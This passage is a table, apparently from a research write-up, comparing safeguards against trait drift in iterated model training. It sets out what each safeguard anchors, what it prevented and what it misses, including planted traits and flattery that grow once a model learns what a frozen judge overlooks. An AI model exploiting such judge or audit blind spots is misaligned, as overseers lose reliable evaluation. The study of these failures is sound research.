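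| Restart | The starting weights | Growth of planted traits under DPO | Slow growth, over dozens of rounds, of a leaning the original model already has |
| Penalty with a frozen reference | The model from which training measures distance | None separately from a restart | Growth of a trait when the weights carry over |
| Frozen or independent judge | The standard of selection | Falling quality of generated digits | Growth of flattery once the model has learned what the judge misses |
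| Program that checks answers | The definition of a correct answer | Mistakes in stated rules, in prompt-only chains | Changes in flattery or opinions; refusals declined despite such a check |
| Written constitution | The wording of the intended values | None | Changes in how successive models interpret the text |
| Human audits | The original model as a point of comparison, if reviewers keep it | None in a controlled comparison | Habits that reviewers like or fail to notice |
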